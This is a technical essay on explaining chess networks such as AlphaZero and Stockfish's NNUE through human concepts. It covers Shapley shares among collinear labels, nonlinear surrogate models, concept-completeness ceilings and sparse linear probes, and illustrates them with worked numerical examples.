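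The two labels share 0.356 of the variance, which either could predict without the other, so there is no basis in the data for crediting it to one of them. Very different weights can also predict almost equally well. A model that gave both labels a weight of 0.36 would have an R² of 0.469, which is 0.025 below the maximum.

More positions would make the estimated weights more precise, but the labels would still share 0.356 of the variance. With 200 independent positions, the 95% margin of error on mobility's weight would be about 0.16, which is larger than the weight itself. With 100,000, it would be less than 0.01.

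### Raw and standardised weights

A raw weight depends on the label's unit. Standardising both the label and the target removes the unit:

standardised weight = raw weight × (standard deviation of the label ÷ standard deviation of the target)

But standardising makes the weight depend on the sample. Suppose each extra pawn adds 0.1 to the prediction. The standardised weight is 0.6 in a lopsided sample, where the standard deviation is 3 pawns for material and 0.5 for the value estimate. It falls to 0.33 in a balanced sample, where the standard deviations are 1 pawn and 0.3, even though an extra pawn has the same effect on the network's evaluation in both.

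McGrath and colleagues standardised the labels for AlphaZero but not the value estimates, so each label's weight depends on how much that label varies in human games. In a sample of endgames, where Stockfish's king-safety term is usually small, the weight for king safety would probably be lower even if AlphaZero treated an exposed king the same way.

Raw weights can reveal little about how important each term is. In Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, all thirteen terms have a weight of 1 because the programmers built their importance into the terms themselves. According to Pálsson, material can reach thousands of centipawns and king safety hundreds, while most other terms are smaller. Standardised weights would reflect those differences but would still not determine how to divide the credit among overlapping terms.

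### Averaging over every order

Shapley shares divide the overlap by averaging each concept's contribution over every order. For concept i in a list of p concepts, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p! ] × [ R²(S and i) − R²(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of concepts that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i. The second is the increase in R² from adding i to S.

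With two concepts, each order counts for half:

material: ½ × 0.490 + ½ × 0.134 = 0.312

mobility: ½ × 0.360 + ½ × 0.004 = 0.182

When two concepts overlap, each gets credit for what only it can explain, plus half of what both can explain. Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces its use in regression to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who arrived at the same method without using Shapley's name.

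Pálsson and Björnsson sampled the orders in which the thirteen terms can enter the regression, of which there are 6.2 billion. They could have calculated each term's share exactly, because the terms form only 8,192 different sets and a computer can fit that many small regressions quickly.

Other rules divide the same total differently:

| Rule | Material | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution when added first | 0.490 | 0.360 |
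| Contribution when added last | 0.134 | 0.004 |
| Shapley share | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| Weight × correlation with the value | 0.428 | 0.067 |
| Proportional share | 0.479 | 0.016 |

The shares from each of the last three rules add up to 0.494, apart from rounding. The weight-times-correlation rule can produce negative shares. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) illustrates this problem for a similar rule based on covariances. The proportional rule gives more influence to orders that favour concepts with a large contribution of their own. With two concepts, it divides the total in proportion to what each adds when it goes in last. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) compares this rule with Shapley's.

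### Objections to Shapley shares

One objection is that a concept can receive credit even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose mobility's correlation with the value were 0.56 instead of 0.60. Its overlap with material would then explain the whole correlation (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). Mobility would have zero weight in a model that included material, but its Shapley share would still be 0.157.

A defender of the share can reply that it measures how well a concept predicts the evaluation, not whether the network uses the concept. The mobility of both sides alone still predicts 31% of the variance in the evaluation, and the share reflects that. A zero weight also wouldn't prove that the network ignores mobility, since the material label might be capturing some of mobility's effect.

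The proportional rule would give mobility nothing in this case, but it is more sensitive to small changes than the Shapley split. If mobility's correlation with the value rose from 0.60 to 0.65, its proportional share would rise from 0.016 to 0.103, while its Shapley share would rise only from 0.182 to 0.223.

The shares also depend on the list of concepts. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) points out that identical variables split the credit equally, so each share approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Adding copies can also take credit away from other concepts. Adding a second, identical mobility label to the example leaves R² at 0.494 but lowers material's share from 0.312 to 0.253. Mobility's total share rises from 0.182 to 0.241 (0.121 for each label). Splitting mobility into several similar labels therefore makes it look more important.

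Researchers can prevent this by grouping related labels and adding each group to the model as a unit. In the example, this restores the original shares. But researchers have to choose the groups, and it isn't obvious whether a bishop-pair label belongs with material or with piece placement.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* recommends measuring instead how much worse the fit would be without a variable, after removing the effect of its correlation with the others. For a linear model with standardised labels, this is the square of the weight, or 0.37 for material and 0.01 for mobility. If two labels are perfect copies, the confidence interval is infinitely wide, which the paper considers appropriate because the data can't separate them. For chess, though, the result describes positions in which mobility is unrelated to material, which are rare in real games.

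Shapley's rule also treats all orders alike, although an extra rook creates mobility but not the reverse. The 0.004 gained by adding mobility after material is the right figure for what mobility adds to a piece count. Confidence intervals like those in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) can show how precise the shares are, but not whether dividing the overlap equally suits the question.

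### The shares for NNUE and the handcrafted evaluation

The table gives Pálsson and Björnsson's shares for both evaluations. The NNUE shares add up to 0.749, not to the reported R², so the last column gives each NNUE share as a percentage of 0.749.

| Term | NNUE | Handcrafted | NNUE, % of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3 |
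| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| The other six terms | 0.009 | 0.026 | 1.2 |

Material accounts for 55% of what the terms explain in NNUE and 57% in the handcrafted evaluation. These percentages hardly support Pálsson and Björnsson's conclusion, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, that NNUE puts less weight on material. Material explains a smaller share of NNUE's total score mostly because the terms together explain less of that score.

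King safety, by contrast, falls from 8.6% of the total to 2.5%, while passed pawns rise from 4.5% to 7.3%. These percentages are reliable only if the unexplained error in the NNUE total affected all the terms about equally.

Comparing one term across the two columns is safer than comparing two terms within a column. If both columns come from the same positions, the correlations among the labels are identical, so they can't by themselves cause a difference between the columns.

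### Does NNUE judge king safety in another way?

King safety's share may be small because NNUE has found a better way to judge it, as Pálsson and Björnsson infer, or because king safety has less effect on NNUE's score.

The probes help to distinguish between these explanations. If NNUE computed the same king-safety figure as the old formula but gave it a third of the weight, a probe should still recover the label accurately, because multiplying a number by a constant doesn't make it harder to predict. But the probes recovered king safety and threats worst of all the labels. This supports the idea that NNUE measures king safety differently, although the probes were linear and might have missed a figure that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

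The other evidence comes from positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. Pálsson and Björnsson print two in which the handcrafted evaluation treats king safety as the most important factor and prefers the attacker, while NNUE correctly gives the defender a slight edge. However, selecting positions where the evaluations disagree makes the handcrafted king-safety term look worse than it is. A large king-safety score is one of the few things that can outweigh the other terms, and unusually large estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Such a sample would therefore contain some exaggerated king-safety scores even if the term were right on average.

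King safety doesn't explain every disagreement either. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, lists all the terms for a complicated middlegame position in which the handcrafted evaluation puts Black ahead by 1.00 and NNUE puts White ahead by 1.54. The king-safety term favours Black by only 0.27 in its middlegame version and 0.07 in its endgame version. Material and passed pawns each favour Black by much more.

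Still, NNUE probably discounts attacks that don't work, because it learned mainly from search scores, and a search can often establish whether an attack succeeds.

Pálsson and Björnsson's interpretation is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by splitting the king-safety label into its parts and refitting the model. If R² rose substantially, NNUE would be using king safety but giving its parts different weights from the old formula. If it didn't, the network might be using features that none of the labels capture, or king safety might matter less to its score.

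### Does winnable owe its rank to the total score?

Winnable comes second for NNUE, with a quarter of the credit. Its rank may be misleading, because the program computes the label from the sum of the other terms.

The Stockfish 12 code in the Debian archive shows how closely the label can track the total score. In many ordinary endings, the program multiplies the endgame score by (36 + 7 × the stronger side's pawns) ÷ 64, up to a maximum of 1. Apart from the complexity adjustment, the label is therefore about −0.22 times the endgame score when the stronger side has two pawns, and about −0.44 times when it has none. Within each of these two groups of endings, the label is almost a copy of the total score with the sign reversed.

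A label like that gets a large Shapley share even if it adds nothing. Suppose one of thirteen labels were exactly proportional to the handcrafted score. It would come first in one of every thirteen orders and explain everything in those orders, so its share of the handcrafted evaluation would be at least 1/13, or 0.077. It would also come before material in half of the orders and take much of material's credit. The real label is an imperfect substitute because its relationship to the score changes from position to position, but a share of 0.147 or 0.187 is not surprising.

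The regression weights also suggest that winnable gets some of its credit from overlap with other concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson report that NNUE gives winnable less weight than the handcrafted evaluation does, yet winnable's Shapley share is higher for NNUE. In the invented example, mobility also had a small weight and a large share, and it got most of its credit from its overlap with material.

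They also found that probes recovered the winnable concept more than four times as accurately after NNUE's first layer as from its input. The network may learn which endings are hard to win. But activations that encode the overall score would also help predict any label that contains that score, so the probe result has the same problem as the Shapley share.

NNUE probably recognises some drawish endings, since many are common and easy to identify from the pieces left. Even so, much of winnable's credit probably belongs to the total score. If leaving winnable out barely lowered R², the concept's second place would be largely an artefact of the overlap, but Pálsson and Björnsson don't report R² without it.

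### AlphaZero's negative weight on imbalance

Imbalance has a small negative weight in the AlphaZero regression, but McGrath and colleagues describe its contribution to the prediction as "negligible". The weight is therefore weak evidence that the network evaluates positions slightly lower when they have features Stockfish's term rewards, such as the bishop pair.

Collinearity is a simpler explanation. A label gets a negative weight whenever its correlation with the value is lower than its overlap with the other labels would predict. Suppose material has a correlation of 0.7 with the value and 0.6 with imbalance. The overlap alone would give imbalance a correlation of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6) with the value. If the actual correlation is 0.40, imbalance gets a weight of −0.03, even though positions with a favourable imbalance tend to have higher values.

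In this example, imbalance would explain 0.16 of the variance by itself but add less than 0.001 to a model that already includes material. Its Shapley share would be 0.08. "Negligible" would fairly describe what imbalance adds to the model, but not how well it predicts the evaluation by itself.

AlphaZero may also judge imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues mention that earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games suggested this, and their probes recovered the imbalance label less accurately from the later layers of the trained network. The negative weight adds little to that evidence.

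### Giving credit to pieces instead of concepts

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) uses Shapley's rule to divide the evaluation of a single position among its pieces. The method removes pieces in every combination, uses an engine to evaluate each resulting position, and converts the scores into White's winning chances. Its baseline is a board with only the two kings, which counts as 50%.

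In Spinnato's first example, White has rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen, and the chances are equal. The queen's contribution depends on what is already on the board:

| Other pieces on the board | White's chances without the queen | With the queen | Change | Proportion of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 1.7% | −48.3 | 1/3 |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% | 27.7% | −70.6 | 1/6 |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% | 28.3% | −69.7 | 1/6 |
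| Both rooks | 99.7% | 50.0% | −49.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is −56 percentage points. Each rook gets +28, so the three contributions cancel out and White's chances stay at 50%.

Removing each piece only once, from the full board, is quicker, but the resulting values need not add up to the network's evaluation. Stockfish's developers added a display of piece values calculated this way in 2021. In Sobczyk's middlegame example, the values add up to +16.2 pawns for White, while NNUE evaluates the position at +1.54. By this measure, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's 5.0, and Black would be better off without the pawn on h4.

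Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, removed one piece at a time from more than half a million positions from grandmaster games and measured the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation. On average, a queen was worth 5.14 pawns and a rook 3.77, below the usual nine and five. The researchers suggest that this is because Stockfish's score now reflects winning chances, and losing a queen reduces those chances only somewhat more than losing a knight when either loss is usually decisive. They acknowledge that removing pieces one at a time ignores the interactions between them.

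Spinnato's method changes the engine's input and runs the engine again, so a piece that never affects the evaluation gets no credit. This is an important advantage over the concept shares.

But the altered boards can be very unlike real games. When a board is illegal, Spinnato switches the side to move and, if that doesn't help, sets White's chances to 50%. One white pawn appears to help Black because White could give checkmate on several of the boards without it. The kings can't receive any credit, since an engine can't evaluate a board without them. The number of boards also doubles with each additional piece. The original position has 30 pieces besides the kings, but Spinnato puts the practical limit at around 14, which takes about five minutes.

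The engines also searched each board, for up to five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one, so the results describe evaluations made with the help of search. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a game against AlphaZero. Stockfish put White's chances at 91%, and Leela put them at 67%. Stockfish gave White's advanced rook much more credit than Black's queen, while Leela gave the two pieces about the same credit. Some of that difference could come from the searches instead of the networks.

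A piece's credit doesn't explain why the piece matters. In another example, a white rook with open lines gets 0.56 and a trapped black rook gets 0.32. A chess player can see that mobility is the likely reason for the difference, but removing a rook also changes material, threats and king safety.

The rules of chess often make it impossible to change one concept without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to the king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so the label for whether the opponent can capture the queen can't change without changing the label for check.

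## Allowing interactions: nonlinear models on the same concepts

A linear surrogate model can fail to explain half of the network's evaluation even when the concept labels completely determine it. This is because the model gives each concept a single weight, but in chess the importance of one concept often depends on another.

### A pawn, two bishops and a missing product

Suppose an extra pawn wins the game unless the bishops stand on opposite colours, in which case the game is a draw. The label m is +1 if the side to move has the extra pawn and −1 if the opponent has it. The label o is 1 if the bishops stand on opposite colours and 0 if they don't. All four combinations of m and o are equally common.

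| Extra pawn (m) | Opposite colours (o) | Value estimate | Linear prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The value estimates have a variance of 0.5 and the best linear model has a mean squared error of 0.25, so its R² is 0.5. It gives o a weight of zero, because opposite-coloured bishops help whichever side is behind and so favour neither side on average. Putting the sum inside a tanh doesn't raise R². But the value is exactly m − m × o, so adding the product of the two labels raises R² to 1 without any new information about the board.

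The product also changes how much of the explanation is attributed to each concept. The pawn label explains 0.5 alone and the bishop label explains nothing alone, but together they explain everything once the model can multiply them. Their Shapley shares are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, whereas in the linear model the pawn label accounts for all of the 0.5 explained.

A linear model can do even worse. Suppose one label gives the colour of the squares a bishop moves on, another gives the colour of the squares its own pawns block, and the bishop is bad when the two match. The two labels together determine whether the bishop is bad, but neither predicts it alone, so a linear model explains 0%.

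Stockfish's programmers wrote some of these interactions into the handcrafted terms. The winnable term, for example, reduces the score in many endings with opposite-coloured bishops. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes an engine that learned its own evaluation, notes that Stockfish's material score used a polynomial to capture how pieces work together. A linear model on the handcrafted terms therefore includes only the interactions that the programmers wrote in, at the strength they chose.

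NNUE probably uses many other interactions. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes each player's input to the original network as an outer product with 41,024 entries, essentially pairing every king square with every other piece on every square. A white knight on f5 can therefore have one weight when Black's king is on g8 and another when the king is on c8.

### A ladder of models

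Researchers can find out how much of a shortfall comes from the form of the model by keeping the list of concepts fixed and fitting increasingly flexible models to it.

| Model | What it adds | What a gain over the previous row means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one weight for each concept | |
| Additive curves | a curve for each concept in place of the weight | a concept's effect is not proportional to its label |
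| Pairwise products | a weight for each pair of concepts | the effect of one concept depends on another |
| Boosted trees | combinations of several concepts, with thresholds | three or more concepts act together, or an effect starts abruptly |
| Small neural network | smooth combinations of all the concepts | the trees fitted some smooth pattern badly |

An additive curve could show, for example, that danger to the king hardly matters until it reaches a certain level. Thirteen terms have 78 pairwise products, which are still fairly easy to interpret because each has a chess meaning, such as "king safety matters more when the opponent has more mobility".

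A decision tree sorts positions by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether one side is more than a pawn ahead, and predicts one number for each set of answers. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the previous trees. A tree with two levels of questions can combine at most two concepts, and a tree with three levels at most three. Researchers can add one level at a time until the predictions stop improving to see how many concepts have to act together.

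The tanh should stay on the outside at every step. Suppose two advantages each contribute 1.0 to the sum inside the tanh. Either one alone gives a value of 0.76, and both together give 0.96, rather than the 1.52 you get by adding the two values. The second advantage adds little only because the side ahead is already close to winning. A model without the tanh would need a negative product term to fit this, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the two advantages interfere with each other.

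If additive curves or a few products close most of the gap, the chess network's evaluation is still fairly easy to explain in human terms. If only a neural network fitted to the concepts closes it, the concepts contain the necessary information, but a person would not learn much from the fitted model. Pálsson describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability, because a more complex surrogate imitates the chess network better but is harder to understand.

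### Guarding against overfitting

Flexible models can also raise R² on their training data by fitting chance patterns. The 116 narrow concepts written for AlphaZero form 6,670 pairs. Suppose a linear model explains 50% of the variance and the products of these pairs have no real effect. With 100,000 independent training positions, adding all the products would still raise R² to about 0.53 on those positions, but lower it to about 0.46 on new ones.

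Measuring R² on separate test games exposes overfitting, but only if the researchers haven't also used those games to choose the model. If they try fifty combinations of tree depth and learning rate and report the best test result, that result will tend to be too high because it was selected partly by luck. The usual remedy is to fit the models on one set of games, choose the settings on a second and run a single final test on a third.

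Tang and colleagues trained networks to predict how much removing a piece changes Stockfish 17's evaluation. They split their data by game, but their larger networks still fitted the training positions better than the validation positions. On games played in 2023, their largest type of network had an average error of 53 centipawns in training and 65 in validation, while their small networks averaged 78 in both.

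### No published fit for Stockfish or Leela

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a nonlinear model that predicts NNUE's evaluation or Leela's value estimate from a fixed list of human concepts and reports the share explained. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson used only linear surrogates. McGrath and colleagues added a tanh but no interactions.

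The half of NNUE's evaluation that the thirteen terms left unexplained may therefore consist partly of interactions between those terms. NNUE's king-dependent input and its eight sub-networks for different numbers of pieces make this likely, but nobody has measured how much the interactions contribute. Measuring it would be easy, because Stockfish 14.1 can produce the labels and the scores, and fitting boosted trees with thirteen inputs to 100,000 positions takes only minutes on an ordinary computer.

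The experiments by Tang and colleagues are a useful comparison because they separate a lack of flexibility from a lack of information. Three of their networks had no information beyond the type, colour and square of the piece to be valued. One had two hidden layers, another had three, and the last also received the squared coordinates. Their average errors differed by less than one centipawn. Adding a compressed description of the whole board reduced the error by 13% on one dataset and 16% on the other. More flexibility made little difference because the short description of the piece lacked the necessary information.

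### The ceiling for any model

For a given list of concepts, there is a limit that no model can exceed. Let c stand for all the concept labels of a position and v for its value estimate. A model receives only c, so it has to make the same prediction for every position with the same labels. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average value of those positions, E[v|c]. The variance of v then splits into two parts:

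Var(v) = Var(E[v|c]) + E[Var(v|c)]

The first part is the variation between groups of positions with different labels, which a perfect model would capture. The second is the average variation within the groups, which no model can capture. The highest possible share explained is therefore

ceiling = Var(E[v|c]) ÷ Var(v)

In the bishop example, the ceiling is 1 with both labels. Without the bishop label, the average value would be +0.5 when one side has an extra pawn and −0.5 when the other does. These averages have a variance of 0.25, and dividing by the total variance of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.5. A linear model explains 50% in both cases, but a concept is missing only in the second.

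*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines the same limit in terms of error. Its "model completeness error" is the smallest root mean squared error with which any function of the concepts can reproduce a network's output. The ceiling is 1 − (model completeness error)² / Var(v). Nobody can try every function, so a fitted model's R² on new positions is only a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from sampling error.

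Positions with equal labels but different values set an upper bound on how much any model using only those labels can explain. Tang and colleagues show two positions with a black bishop on g7. White's pawns block the bishop's diagonal in the first, and the bishop attacks a pawn on c3 in the second. The network that received only the piece and its square gave both bishops a value of 539 centipawns, because its inputs were identical. The network that also received the board gave them values of 453 and 950.

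For two positions drawn at random from those with the same labels, half the squared difference between their values is, on average, equal to Var(v|c). If the values are +0.6 and +0.2, for example, the estimate is 0.4²/2 = 0.08. Suppose 30% of the positions in a sample have at least one exact match, the average estimate for those positions is 0.06, and Var(v) is 0.15. The matched positions alone account for 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 of unexplained variance, so

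ceiling ≤ 1 − 0.018/0.15 = 0.88

This assumes that the other 70% of positions have no unexplained variance. If they have as much as the matched positions, the ceiling is 1 − 0.06/0.15, or 0.60. Boosted trees that reached 0.55 would then explain nearly all the variance that the concepts can explain. But matched positions may not be typical, since exact matches are most common when few pieces remain and many labels are zero.

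Fortresses, where the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break, are a good place to look for large differences in value between similar positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still gave a score of +7, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Another position with the same material, and perhaps similar mobility and king safety, could be an easy win. A network that evaluates the fortress as a draw will give the two positions very different values.

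Exact matches are rare when the labels are continuous scores. Rounding the labels creates more matches but discards information, so the result is no longer an upper bound for the original labels. For example, two positions that differ by half a pawn in king safety might get the same rounded label, and part of the difference between their values would then come from king safety.

### Concept completeness

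The same idea applies well beyond chess. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for networks that classify images or text:

completeness = (best accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

The score is 0 if the concepts are no better than guessing and 1 if they are enough to match the network. "Best" means the best of all possible functions of the concepts. In practice, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network with 500 hidden units to turn the concept scores back into activations, then passed those through the remaining layers of the original network. This takes the original network's structure into account and requires less computation than training a complete replacement.

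They chose this definition partly because importance scores that assume a linear relationship can miss interactions between concepts. In their example, a network's output depends on whether the number of active concepts is odd or even. A list of all the concepts has a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one of them reduces it to 0. A low completeness score therefore doesn't mean the concepts on the list are unimportant.

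Yeh and colleagues measured accuracy against the correct answers, which correspond to game results in chess. Kůr and colleagues measured agreement with the network's own outputs, which correspond to its value estimates.

Neither measure shows that people can understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues point out that a complete set of concepts may make no sense to people, and Kůr and colleagues say that what the concepts mean needs to be evaluated separately. Chess labels avoid the most obvious form of this problem because people wrote them, but a model can still use them in ways that have little to do with their meaning.

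### When the model rebuilds the board

If a label gave every position its own serial number, no two positions would share a label, so the upper bound from matched positions would be 1 even though the label explained nothing. A long list of real concepts can have the same effect. Just 17 yes-or-no labels have 131,072 combinations, enough to give each of 100,000 positions its own. Stockfish's thirteen terms are scores with many possible values, so most middlegame positions in a sample of that size probably have a unique combination of scores. The upper bound would then be close to 1 even if the terms were unrelated to the network's evaluation.

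A detailed list of chess facts, unlike a serial number, would help predict the evaluations of new positions. *Giraffe* used 363 inputs, including the coordinates of every piece, how far each bishop, rook and queen can move in each direction, and the least valuable attacker and defender of every square. A person can understand each of these inputs, and together they describe the board almost completely.

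Giraffe's developer chose these inputs by training networks to predict Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation on 5 million positions, but didn't report the share of it they explained. A network with these inputs then learned by playing against itself, starting from basic knowledge of material. Its score on the Strategic Test Suite rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000, comparable to the best engines of the time. The network had learned to evaluate positions for itself, using the inputs only as a convenient description of the board, so its score doesn't show that the coordinates of the pieces explain good chess.

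The same could happen with a surrogate model that receives hundreds of narrow concepts. If it reconstructed the piece positions from pins, pawn files and attacked squares, it could learn patterns that have no label. Its high R² would then reflect what the surrogate itself had learned about chess.

### Controls

The simplest safeguard is to use a short list of concepts. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) notes that engines such as Stockfish compute hundreds of intermediate features, but uses only ten top-level terms to describe positions. Researchers could start with a list of that length and report how R² changes as they add narrower concepts. Rounding the labels, for example to the nearest quarter of a pawn, would also make it harder to identify individual positions from small differences in the scores.

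Researchers should keep the model's capacity (its size and flexibility) fixed when they compare lists of concepts. Otherwise, a longer list might do better only because it came with a larger network. The network should also be fairly small, since a small network can learn less chess on its own.

A network of the same size given the raw board provides a baseline. If this baseline explains 40% of the value estimate and the concept model explains 80%, the concepts supply knowledge that a small network can't easily learn. If both explain 80%, the concept model may be using its labels only as another description of the board.

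In the hobby project *Sable*, shubhxho made a similar comparison by training a network with 32 hidden neurons to predict the scores from a small engine's search, both with and without 166 additional inputs for mobility, pawn structure, king attackers and similar concepts.

| Predictor | Correlation with the search score | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's handcrafted formula | 0.937 | 0.88 |
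| Network with the raw board | 0.955 | 0.91 |
| Network with the raw board and concepts | 0.970 | 0.94 |

Increasing the hidden layer from 16 to 128 neurons made little difference, but adding the concept inputs reduced the root mean squared error from 161 to 130 centipawns. The concepts evidently gave a small network information it couldn't compute from the squares alone. But the raw board alone gave 0.91, so the 0.94 can't count as the share that concepts explain. Measuring that share would require a network with the 166 concept inputs and no board, which the project didn't test. The project also left out positions where the best move was a capture, and its target came from a much weaker engine than Stockfish or Leela.

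If researchers shuffle the labels among the positions, R² on the test games should fall to about zero, and a higher figure would suggest a mistake in the data. They can also replace the concepts with the same number of arbitrary functions of the board, such as random weighted sums of which pieces stand on which squares. These functions have no chess meaning but still carry information about the position, so a concept list is informative only to the extent that it explains more of the evaluation than they do.

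### Adding a channel for what the concepts miss

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human concepts from its input, then uses only those concepts to produce its answer. Such models often lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, so researchers have added a side channel that passes unlabelled information to the final step. A chess version could combine concept labels with a small network that receives the board as the side channel. The contribution of that network might then show how much the concepts leave out.

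A model's reliance on its side channel is a poor measure of what the concepts miss if the part of the model that uses the concepts is too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a linear model needs its side channel whenever the answer depends on an interaction between concepts, even if the concepts contain all the necessary information. In the bishop example, the side channel would supply the missing product. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of inputs for which the model's answer stays the same when a value unrelated to the input replaces the side channel. For a value estimate, researchers could compare R² with and without the side channel.

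The model can also use the side channel for information that the concepts could provide, because ordinary training does not favour the concepts. Debot and Marra add a penalty for relying on the side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches the side channel off at random during training, so that the model has to use the concepts where it can.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead model the concepts and the side channel as statistically dependent, so the side channel changes when a user corrects a concept. This is useful for correcting predictions, but it makes the side channel less suitable for measuring what the concepts miss, because part of its content overlaps with that of the concepts.

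Their test design would transfer well to chess, however. They took 112 concepts that fully determine the species in a set of bird photographs and cut the list to 22, deliberately leaving a gap. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the true concepts and an unrestricted network on the images. Chess researchers could remove king safety from a concept list and check whether their method detects the loss.

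Training the two parts in sequence would measure the gap more cleanly. Researchers would fit the best nonlinear model on the concepts alone, freeze it, and then train a network on the raw board to predict the residual. If the concept model explains 70% of the value estimate and the board network raises this to 95%, the additional 25 percentage points come from information that the labels lack or from interactions that the concept model failed to learn. Making the concept model more flexible should reduce the share from missed interactions but not the share from missing information.

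## Probing the network's interior, and why it favours concepts with names

The best-known evidence that AlphaZero's network contains human chess concepts comes from probes, which predict a concept label from the network's activations. Probes can show where in the network and when in training a concept appears. But a probe needs a label to predict, so it can only find concepts that somebody has already named and programmed.

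### A probe for every label, layer and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues recorded the 16,384 activations after each of the 20 blocks in AlphaZero's network, which they also call layers, and fitted a weighted sum of those activations to each label. For labels that take a range of values, such as mobility, they chose the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) × Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

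Here z stands for a position's activations, c for its label and N for the number of training positions. The first part is the mean squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights that sets most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. Statisticians call this sparse regression. The researchers wanted a probe too simple to compute chess relationships itself, and the penalty also guards against overfitting. They chose the penalty's strength, λ, separately for each probe from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, using 30,000 validation positions. For yes-or-no labels, they put the weighted sum through the function σ, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

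They repeated this for checkpoints, versions of the network saved at different points in training. Each concept gets a grid of scores, with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. For a label with a range of values, the score is R² on 30,000 test positions. For a yes-or-no label, it is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

McGrath and colleagues compared these scores with those of three baselines: probes on the raw input, probes on a network with random weights, and probes trained to predict random numbers. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere.

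A probe can predict a label better from a later layer than from the board itself, even though the network can't add information that its input lacks. This is possible because a probe can only compute a weighted sum, and the network can rearrange the information in the input until a weighted sum is enough to predict the label. McGrath and colleagues interpret a rise in R² as a measure of how far the network has done this.

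### What the probes could and couldn't recover

For Stockfish 8's total score, R² was very low early in training and began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Many other labels followed a similar course, with scores that stayed low until about 32,000 steps, then rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth. Some of the gradual rise across layers comes from the network's design. Each step of the computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's attack across the board.

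Probes recovered some labels poorly at every layer, and a few labels scored close to zero throughout. A disproportionate share of the poorly recovered labels concerned pawns, including the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a lone bishop.

By contrast, probe scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked in an early layer of well-trained networks and then fell sharply. By the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, a linear probe could no longer recover imbalance. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information in an intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

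Stockfish's material term depends partly on where the pieces stand, so the fall for material doesn't mean that AlphaZero loses the information about who has more pieces. When the researchers instead used a plain count with the conventional piece values, the difference between the two sides became easier to recover in deeper layers.

The plain count also shows how much the penalty affects the results. Probes could recover one side's material from any layer, even from the raw input, but could recover the difference between the sides only after training. This seems strange, because a weighted sum of the raw input can compute the difference exactly by adding the piece values on every square.

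The exact formula for the difference in material needs a weight for each type of piece on each square. The absolute values of these weights add up to 2,656, so the penalty is about 8 even at the lowest setting of λ. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2 pawns, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of only 4, which is less than the exact formula's penalty. One side's material needs half as many weights, for a penalty of about 4, but it varies much more during a game. If its standard deviation is 10 pawns, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 100, far more than the exact formula's penalty.

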